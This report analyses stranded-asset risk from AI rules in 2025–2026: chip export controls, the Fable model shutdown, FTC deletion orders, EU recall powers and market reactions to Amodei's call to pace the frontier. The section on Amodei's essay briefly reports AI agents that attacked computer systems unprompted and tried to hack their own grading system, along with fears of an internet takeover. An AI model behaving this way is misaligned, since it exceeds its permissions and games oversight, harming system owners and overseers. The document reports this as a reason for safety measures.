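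Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's H20 inventory "cannot be sold or repurposed", Fortune (2025) reported. The analyst Richard Windsor explained in Mobile World Live that the H20 had about 14% of the H100's computing throughput, so customers outside China, who could buy an H100 or something newer, had little use for it. Huang also said that Nvidia could not cut the chip down further to satisfy the new rule, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Takes $4.5B Inventory Charge Due to Chip Trade Policy*.

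Export controls on the A800 and H800 had caused Nvidia much less trouble in October 2023. Those chips differed from Nvidia's standard ones mainly in the speed of the links between chips, so other customers could use them, and Nvidia told investors to expect no meaningful near-term effect on its results. The company, destination and type of rule were the same in both years, but the H20 was much weaker than the chips Nvidia sold everywhere else.

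Huang's description was slightly too bleak. In August, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million, or 4%, of the earlier charge.

The write-down understates the loss in one respect, because accounts value unsold chips at what they cost to make, whereas V₀ in the stranding formula is what they would have earned. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Some of those lost sales were of chips Nvidia had not yet made, which is a loss to shareholders but not a stranded asset.

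Investors priced in both kinds of loss. Nvidia's shares fell about 7% the day after the announcement, while the US market fell about 2%. The difference amounted to more than $100 billion of Nvidia's market value, over twenty times the charge. Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market, so the rule probably caused only part of that difference.

### How sales to China stand in late 2026

The US government began to reverse the decision within three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences, and in August the Trump administration announced plans to take 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, Fortune (2025) reported. Those issues were not resolved. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about security risks in the chip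 and discouraged companies from buying it, and H20 sales for the quarter came to about $50 million.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, moved chips such as Nvidia's H200, a stronger relative of the H100, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). Sales picked up briefly. On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

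| Quarter ending | Licensed or China-specific chips sold to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | 12% |
| July 2025 | none | 0% |
| July 2026 | under $0.9 billion | under 1% |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 2% |

Nvidia has hardly needed the Chinese market. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October 2026 quarter, about double that of a year earlier. A smaller chip designer with the same unsold inventory could have gone bankrupt.

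The sequence also suggests that repealing a rule does not fully reverse the losses it caused. While Nvidia waited for licences to sell the H20, the chip fell further behind newer ones, and the Chinese government formed its own view of whether companies should buy it. An investor who expects a safety rule to be short-lived should still count part of the loss as permanent.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

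Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent them. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes reports that they leased computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, where operators could legally run the hardware. A BIS (2026) rule intended to stop this workaround took effect on 19 November.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers an advanced AI chip, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is from any of these places.

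The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's calculation speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, a small installation by 2026 standards. Data centres that work as one system count as a single data centre.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to, or transferred within, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Data centres that already supply significant capacity to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would apply to new chips, not those already installed. The threat is still serious, because a data centre that cannot replace ageing chips will eventually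 have little of value left except its building and power supply.

Chips already running in Southeast Asia are probably the least exposed asset, since their owners can rent them to customers from other countries. In August, Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) described its chips as fully used in every cloud it serves and predicted shortages until at least early 2028. Manufacturers can likewise sell undelivered servers to other waiting customers. Buyers are more exposed, because the rule gives only a 30-day grace period to qualifying shipments already on their way. A company without US headquarters may therefore have a finished hall but no licence for the servers it needs.

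Malaysia has the most buildings at risk. Its government approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Much of this remains unspent. A Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The source said operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity and reserved half for Chinese clients because they thought the possible profit outweighed the penalty for not using it. This is one anonymous estimate, and the stranded costs of cancelling an unbuilt project are mostly land, deposits and those penalties.

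The losses reported so far are in share prices and in projects that may not find funding. Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian engineering contractors, each fell by more than 19% at their intraday lows on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Because both companies are contractors, the falls mainly reflect construction orders that investors no longer expect.

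On 24 November the United States also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six related firms, citing a risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. Malaysia then told data-centre operators not to host or serve any of them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that one of the six, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. An owner in that position immediately loses the tenant of a building it still owns.

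American tenants would be the natural replacements, but President Trump announced in November that he wanted to stop US companies from building data centres abroad. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm quoted by Xinhua, estimates that this plan could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity. Together, the two policies would push away customers from the two largest AI markets, which lowers V₁, the value of the buildings in their best remaining use. V₀ may not have been very high either. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the Malaysian industry faced questions about financing and returns before the rule.

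### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

The outcome for Malaysian operators is still uncertain, but the results of China's earlier ban on Bitcoin mining are known. Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to a shared ledger, and the winners receive new coins. In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining. Over the following weeks, provinces with cheap power, including Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan, closed mining sites.

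The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks the Bitcoin network's total computing power and uses location data from mining pools to estimate where the machines are. It estimated China's share at 46% in April 2021. Total computing power fell by 38% in June, and China's reported share dropped to zero in July. Computing power then rose by 20% over July and August, and by December it was back above its May peak, about seven months after China's crackdown began.

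Many of the machines went abroad. Between April and August the US share rose from 17% to 35%, Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18% and Russia's from 7% to 11%. Because the total shrank, these increases overstate the number of machines that moved. Some machines never left China. Cambridge's later figures put China back at 22% in September 2021, which Cambridge attributed to covert mining. Miners can disguise their location, so the figure of zero for China in July was probably wrong.

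Owners therefore lost months of income and paid to move their machines, and some sold them at a discount. Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, paused its sales in June 2021 because used machines were flooding the market. Miners elsewhere gained, so their stranded value S was negative. The network pays out roughly the same number of coins each day regardless of how many machines compete for them, so with 38% of the computing power gone, each remaining machine earned about 60% more.

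Unlike the machines, the sites in China could not be moved abroad. Chinese media reported that owners of small hydropower stations in Sichuan were trying to sell their plants. The rising price of bitcoin in late 2021 helped the machines recover their value because it made new sites abroad worth building quickly, but it did not help the old sites.

### What moves and what stays behind

Bitcoin mining machines can do only one kind of calculation, yet they moved easily to other countries. The H20 could do almost any AI task, but it mostly sat in a warehouse. How well a chip holds its value under new restrictions therefore depends only partly on how many uses it has. There must also be customers outside the reach of the rule who would choose it over the alternatives at a price the seller would accept. A mining machine earns the same coins in Kazakhstan as in Sichuan, whereas an H20 outside China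 competes with much better chips.

A standard AI chip can do many kinds of work, and customers everywhere want it. Suppose a country bans large training runs, and a company has $100 million of new chips there that lose value evenly over five years. If moving the chips takes six months, the company loses about $10 million of their value, plus freight and the cost of a new site. If it had to switch them to inference instead, at 60% of their value as in the earlier example, it would lose $40 million. The building cannot move, so its owner depends on finding a local use for it.

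AI servers are harder to move than mining machines, however. Miners can put their equipment in shipping containers beside a power station, but the newest AI systems need liquid cooling, fast links between thousands of chips and far more power per rack than an ordinary data centre supplies. As long as electricity is the main bottleneck, the wait for a grid connection could use up much of a chip's working life.

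Nvidia has promised some neoclouds minimum revenue on part of their capacity. It also backs the borrowing of some AI developers, who it expects will account for about a quarter of its business next year. Nvidia tells investors that the risk is limited because it can redeploy the chips to other customers. That argument is reasonable if one developer fails, but it is much weaker if a safety rule hits all the leading developers at once, because the customers who would normally take over the chips would be cutting back too. Nvidia would then owe money on its guarantees just as new orders fell.

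### When many countries share a rule

Machines forced out of one country by a rule can move to others, but those countries need enough capacity to host them. If a share s of the world's machines has to leave, the remaining countries must increase their own capacity by s ÷ (1 − s) to take them all. China had 46% of bitcoin mining, so moving every machine would have required an 85% increase elsewhere.

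In a 2025 study of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their data and China about 15%. If China banned a type of AI work, other countries would need 18% more capacity to take all its chips. If the United States did, they would need four times their current capacity, and no grid outside America could supply that within the life of a chip. A strict American rule could therefore strand chips in America even if no other country joined, unless their owners found permitted work for them at home.

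A group of countries could leave chip owners fewer ways around a domestic rule by combining it with export controls. China's cryptocurrency mining ban applied only within China, so owners could escape it by moving their machines abroad. The November 2026 rule applies to chips wherever they are, and an owner who bought a chip for a permitted purpose still needs a licence to use it for a restricted one. The United States can enforce this abroad because almost all advanced AI chips depend on American technology. If the main chip-producing countries joined, countries that stayed out would struggle to buy new hardware, though they could keep what they already had.

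If every significant country adopted the same rule, as an international cap on training would require, owners would gain nothing by moving their chips abroad. They could use them only for permitted work, and the price of that work would fall as other owners switched to it too. Special-purpose chips would lose the most value. Buildings would fare about the same as under a national rule, since they can't be moved anyway. An international agreement would therefore mainly increase the losses on chips, which a long phase-in would reduce.

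### From national security to safety

BIS based both of its 2026 rules on national security. They aim to keep advanced computing power from particular countries, and they leave everyone else free to use the same chips for the same work. The chips are therefore easier to redeploy than they would be under a safety rule that barred a dangerous activity for all customers. But a safety rule would be less likely to provoke a foreign government into telling its companies not to buy the chips, as China did with the H20.

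Safety rules may also come with more warning than export controls. US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a draft and invite comments before a rule takes effect. Nvidia already held a large stock of H20 chips when it learned of the H20 requirement, and the November rule took effect the day it was published, with comments open until January. An ordinary safety regulation would normally give companies months or years of notice. But a government responding to an AI accident might well use emergency powers, and then the H20 case would be a fair guide to what happens to inventory.

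Several features of export controls would carry over directly to safety rules. A safety rule could use a computing threshold, count linked data centres together, require operators to check who their customers are and what they do, and give existing facilities a short period to comply. Any of these would lower the value of an installation that was legal when its owner built it.

Regulatory thresholds are especially risky for companies that design products to fall just below them. In January 2026 BIS set the limit for case-by-case review at 21,000 units of processing performance per chip, and the H200 falls under it. A chip designer could build a chip that scores 20,900, much as Nvidia built the H20 to fit the 2023 limit. AI developers could respond to a cap on training in the same way, by designing data centres and training runs to fall slightly below it. As algorithms improve and regulators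 lower the cap, these investments would be the first to exceed it.

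## Orders to withdraw or delete an AI model

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls, which it had previously used on chips, to two finished AI models. Their developer, Anthropic, switched both off the same evening. A model's value lies in its weights, which fit on a few hard drives and cost almost nothing to move, so an order against a model destroys value differently from an order against hardware.

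### Why weights lose value quickly

Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the chips and electricity for the final training run of GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million. They found that this cost had been growing about 2.4-fold a year for the most expensive models. If that trend held, a frontier run in mid-2026 cost roughly $700 million.

A buyer with a copy of a model's weights could run the model without paying the developer again, so developers usually keep the weights on servers they control and sell only the model's outputs. Weights therefore have no second-hand market like the one for used H100s, and a lender would struggle to recover money by seizing them. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of this income at the start, so an order to withdraw a published model would strand little value. The order also could not retrieve the copies that other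 people already hold.

The value an order can destroy (V₀ in the stranding formula) is the income the model would still have earned, whatever it cost to train. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, at six to twelve months. If a model's income fades at the same rate, the share still to be earned when a permanent ban arrives would be as follows.

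| Ban takes effect | Income fades with a six-month half-life | Income fades with a twelve-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100% | 100% |
| After 6 months | 50% | 71% |
| After 12 months | 25% | 50% |
| After 24 months | 6% | 25% |

Income probably fades more slowly than this, because companies that have built a model into their software do not switch as soon as a rival model scores higher. Even so, a ban two years after release would usually destroy little value. The danger to investors is an order in the first weeks after release, before the model's income has covered its training cost.

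### The order against Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, particularly cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

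FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) identifies the directive as an "is informed" letter from BIS. Such a letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. Nvidia learned of the H20 requirement in a similar way. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

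The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which researchers at Amazon had reported. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which less capable models on public sale could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that applying the directive's standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

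The White House called the flaw "very serious" but classified the evidence, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay written during the shutdown. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said Anthropic had "refused to fix" an "easily resolved" problem. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

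Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side on the technical point. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. They had not seen the classified evidence either. The administration was also fighting with Anthropic over military use of its models, so outsiders could not tell how much of the order was about safety.

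On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and compute for joint testing.

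### What the shutdown cost

The order did no obvious damage to Anthropic's sales for the quarter. Before the order, the company expected revenue of $10.9 billion for April to June, according to R&D World. It took in $11.6 billion and made its first operating profit (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). But Fable had been on sale for only three days before the order, so we cannot tell from the total how much revenue the model would have added.

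Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in late May, or $2.4 billion over nineteen days. Fable cost $50 per million output tokens (the word fragments a model produces), twice the price of Claude Opus, the next model down. If Fable would have brought in a fifth of sales, and its customers bought the same amount of work from Opus instead, Anthropic would have lost roughly $240 million, or 2% of a quarter's revenue. The lost profit would have been smaller, because Opus is probably cheaper to run.

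Growth slowed in the next quarter, from almost 150% to 45%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a strong rival model from OpenAI, a cool reception for recent versions of Opus, a seasonal dip and customers' dislike of the data-retention rules Anthropic introduced when it launched Fable. Some customers may also have left because of the shutdown, but nobody has published evidence of how many.

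Investors initially marked down Anthropic's value by much more than the lost sales. A futures contract that tracks the company's value fell 3.7%, according to Feedbagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown*. A 3.7% fall from the $965 billion valuation in Anthropic's May funding round would be about $36 billion, roughly 150 times the estimate of lost revenue. The contract had only $8.6 million of open positions, so its price is weak evidence of what the whole company was worth. A fall makes sense, though, because investors also learned from the order that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product without notice.

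FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated what Anthropic's market value would be 90 days after its planned share sale. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, but the low end of its range, which it gave a 10% chance of proving too high, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The low end recovered to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. These are one company's judgements, but it is plausible that a short shutdown made a bad outcome more likely without changing the expected one much. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch had forecast in June.

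The promises to the government place a burden on Anthropic that does not show up in its revenue. The company had a strong reason to settle quickly because it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion, which Semafor observed was hard to do with a key product off the market. The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which makes Fable slightly less useful to the customers who pay most for it. However, working more closely with the government may make another sudden order less likely.

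Chip owners lost little or nothing, since the servers that had run Fable could run Opus. Amazon, whose researchers had found the flaw, was exposed mainly as an investor. Roytburg reported that gains on its Anthropic stake had made up more than half of its record profit in the previous quarter.

### Why a court is little help

An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questioned whether the order was lawful. Export rules control the "release" of technology to foreigners, and Fable's users receive its answers, not its weights. The essay argued that the letter nonetheless targeted the models themselves, because it named each one and required a licence for it.

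A developer with a strong legal case might still gain little from suing. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, in the dispute over military use. Anthropic largely won in a district court in August but lost before a divided appeals panel in September. In October it was still waiting to learn whether the full court would rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If an order blocked sales for eight months, a model whose income halves every six months would lose 60% of its remaining income. Unless a judge suspends the order at the start, the model could be obsolete by the time the developer wins.

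Court challenges protect AI developers less than they protect other owners of stranded assets. A power company that overturns an unlawful closure order after two years still has a power station, but an AI model may have lost much of its value by then. The developer's practical remedy is therefore to negotiate, and its bargaining position gets worse each week.

### Deletion orders from the Federal Trade Commission

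The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. The companies had built the models with data they had obtained or used unlawfully, and the FTC wanted to stop them from keeping the benefit. It did not issue the orders because the models were dangerous.

In December 2019, the FTC issued the first of these orders against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The order required the firm to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them, even in part. The firm had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, so its owners could no longer have sold what it was told to delete.

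Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used customers' pictures to train face-recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. Under a settlement that the FTC announced in January 2021, it had to delete the models it had developed with those pictures. It paid no fine. By then the company had closed the app and renamed itself Paravision. It said it had already released a new model that used none of the app's photos, so it stayed in the face-recognition business.

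WW, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children under 13 through its diet app Kurbo without proper parental consent. In March 2022 it agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms built on them and pay $1.5 million. WW had bought Kurbo in 2018 for about $3 million, and its total revenue in 2021 was about $1.2 billion.

The FTC did not put a value on any of the deleted models, but the circumstances suggest that the losses were small. They are a poor guide to what a similar order would do to a frontier developer. Everalbum could replace its training photos, but a large language model learns from a huge mixture of text, and a developer cannot simply remove one unlawful source from the finished weights. An order with the Cambridge Analytica wording could therefore require a developer to delete a whole model because of a small part of its data. It might also cover later models trained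 on the first model's answers.

Courts and regulators have so far avoided ordering the deletion of models in the largest AI cases. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025, for example, required it to destroy its pirated copies of books but not its models. A frontier developer may be more likely to face a payment like that than a deletion order, because deleting a widely used model would also harm customers who did nothing wrong.

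### The European Union's power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission can also demand safeguards where its own evaluation raises serious concern about a risk to the whole EU. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's May revenue rate, 3% would be about $1.4 billion.

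Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have ordered a model withdrawn or recalled in the four months since. In November 2025 it proposed amendments that would postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but would not change its power to order recalls.

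Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Few of them will earn much by then, so the delay protects developers from almost all stranding on old models. New models get no such delay, but their developers should get some warning, because the Commission can demand documents, test the model and discuss remedies before asking for a withdrawal. A developer would probably have weeks or months to prepare a fix, whereas Anthropic had hours.

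A European withdrawal would also leave the developer free to sell elsewhere. In a smaller case, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy but kept selling it elsewhere, and restored the Italian service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The American order against Fable was more damaging partly because it came from the developer's home government, which has authority over the company's own staff and servers.

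### What the developer can rebuild

After a permanent ban, a developer still has its staff, code and research results, and usually its data. These assets may be worth more than the banned weights. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that final training runs for released models used a minority of it. Most of the rest paid for experiments, whose lessons carry over to the next model.

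A developer loses less from a ban if it can train a permitted replacement. Suppose a model would earn $6 billion in profit over its life, with the rate of profit halving every year, and a regulator bans it at launch. If the developer can train a replacement in four months for $700 million, it loses that sum plus the roughly $1.2 billion of profit it would have earned in those four months. The stranded value is then $1.9 billion, about a third of the model's expected profit.

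Whether a banned model can return to use depends on the reason for the ban. Fable's weights returned to use because the government objected to its safeguards, which Anthropic could improve in two weeks without repeating the expensive training run. If a model were banned because it was trained on unlawful data, the developer would have to train a new one on other data, and the new model might be weaker. Banning a model for being too capable would cost far more, because a successor built with the same data and methods would have the same abilities. The research behind the model would then be stranded along with its weights.

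In June, FutureSearch estimated a 15% chance that the premium tier would never durably return, which would leave Opus's price of $25 as the top of the market in May 2027. That risk lowers the expected top price by a modest 7.5% or so, from $50 to about $46. The reduction would need to be much larger if a ban also blocked successor models. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, according to Mowshowitz, and Williams calculates that paying for it requires annual revenue in the hundreds of billions. If Anthropic were limited to its older models, it would probably not earn that much, and its cloud suppliers would then have to share the loss.

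## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

On Saturday 12 September 2026, three months after the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable without notice, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow progress at the frontier. Share prices the following Monday are some evidence of which companies investors thought would bear the cost of a slowdown.

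### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He had dismissed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Two things had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

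His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

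None of these steps requires a company to buy fewer chips, cancel a data centre or withdraw a model. Amodei wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make each model safe and "does not mean halting model training". Letting evaluators in costs a developer little, but limits on the rate of progress could cost much more, depending on how strict they are.

On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks,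 according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

The 14-day wait covers only research on future models, so Anthropic can still sell a new model during that time. The training delay could be more expensive. If a model's income halves every six months because rivals catch up, a model released six weeks late while rivals keep going loses about 15% of what it would have earned. If every developer waited six weeks, no rival would gain ground and the loss would be much smaller, which gives Amodei a commercial reason to want limits that bind everyone.

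Critics of the follow-up mostly thought it too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. A pause lasting years would outlast most chips now in use, whereas a six-week delay would barely reduce their value.

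### Who supported it, and how the White House answered

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, quickly backed Amodei. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, says four leading American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google) endorsed a potential pause. The word "pause" goes further than Amodei's text.

President Trump did not support the call. He said he worried about losing America's edge over China, and on Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). He also called the threats to safety "a hoax". His adviser David Sacks had repeatedly dismissed such proposals as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

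A White House that opposes a slowdown can obstruct even a voluntary agreement without new legislation, because competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products may break competition law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating even when the public would clearly benefit. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

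### Share prices on 14 September

The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed only 0.48% lower, and more of its members rose than fell. Individual companies moved much more.

| Company | Business | Share price move | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% | Close |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% | Close |
| Intel | Chips | −5.6% | Close |
| AMD and Marvell | Chips | −5% to −6% | Morning |
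| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Close (Tokyo) |
| SpaceX | Rockets and AI | −2% | Close |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | −1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | Hyperscaler | +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | +1.6% | Morning |
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | almost +2% | Morning |
| Adobe | Software | +5.3% | Close |
| Intuit | Software | +5.5% | Close |
| Autodesk | Software | +7.8% | Close |

The closing figures come from Choe, except those for Micron and Intel, which come from Xinhua's Chinese-language market report. The morning figures come from *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), which also reported falls among neoclouds. South Korea's main index closed 3.3% lower because of losses at Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which make the memory that AI chips need.

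The Nasdaq index recovered more than half of its early loss that day, but the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel closed about as far down as they had been in the morning. Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, because they make up much of the communication services sector, which closed 2.79% higher according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The same inference can't be made for Microsoft, because it belongs to the technology sector, which fell 1.67%.

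### Why sellers of chips fell and buyers rose

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. If AI keeps improving quickly, the hyperscalers have to keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can stop adding capacity and collect income from what they already own, so their revenue could keep growing while their spending falls. Luria compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when the company built fewer warehouses, kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged. Nvidia and CoreWeave do not have this choice, because their income depends on other companies continuing to build.

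Bank of America's research arm estimates that the five largest builders will spend about $795 billion in 2026 and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027 (Reuters, *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings*, 2026). If they held spending at the 2026 level, they would keep about $285 billion that chipmakers, construction firms and equipment suppliers now expect to receive in 2027. Most of this would be a transfer between companies, which is why the broad market could fall so little while chip shares fell so much. Holding spending flat would not strand chips already in use, and existing data centres could gain from the resulting scarcity.

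Luria's account works less well where companies have already promised the money. Hyperscalers can cancel plans, but not most of the leases and take-or-pay contracts they have already signed, which the Federal Reserve counted in the trillions of dollars. Neoclouds are exposed through both their debt and their customers, since they borrow to buy chips and then rent many of them to the hyperscalers. On 30 October, shares in CoreWeave fell 11% and shares in Nebius, another neocloud, fell 9% during the day's trading. *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (Moadel, 2026) attributes the falls to surprise signals about spending from Microsoft and Alphabet. Luria's account predicts such falls, and no safety rule caused these.

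The technology analyst Dan Ives doubted that spending was in danger. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, he wrote, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up. Chinese companies would not slow down, and one of them, Z.AI, had just raised $5 billion. On this view, Nvidia would sell about as many chips, but to different customers.

Ives is probably right about a slowdown by two companies acting alone. His objection is weaker against limits on every American developer, because these would also bind Meta, and export controls prevent Chinese companies from buying many of the best chips. Luria himself doubted that any slowdown was under way, because no company had announced a moratorium on training. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the October quarter, which supports that doubt, but customers order chips months ahead, so any effect on orders would show up in revenue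 later.

Other investors thought safety rules might help. Erik Kratz, chief investment officer at Arena Private Wealth, told Reuters that a credible safety framework would make it easier to finance long-lived AI projects, and that the real risk was an overreaction by regulators. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors made a point similar to Luria's, telling Xinhua that slower growth in AI spending might hurt earnings but would improve free cash flow, which would support share prices.

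### How an event study would isolate the effect

An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing a share's actual move with the move that the market alone would predict. The difference is called the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's return. Researchers estimate α and β from the share's returns over earlier months, typically 120 to 250 trading days. β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move.

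Suppose Nvidia's β is 1.8 and its α is close to zero. The market fell 0.48% on 14 September, so Nvidia would be expected to fall 0.86%. It fell 3.36%, an abnormal return of −2.5%. If the share's ordinary unexplained moves have a standard deviation of 1.8% a day, a move of at least this size in either direction happens about one day in six. Nvidia's fall alone would therefore not pass the usual test for statistical significance.

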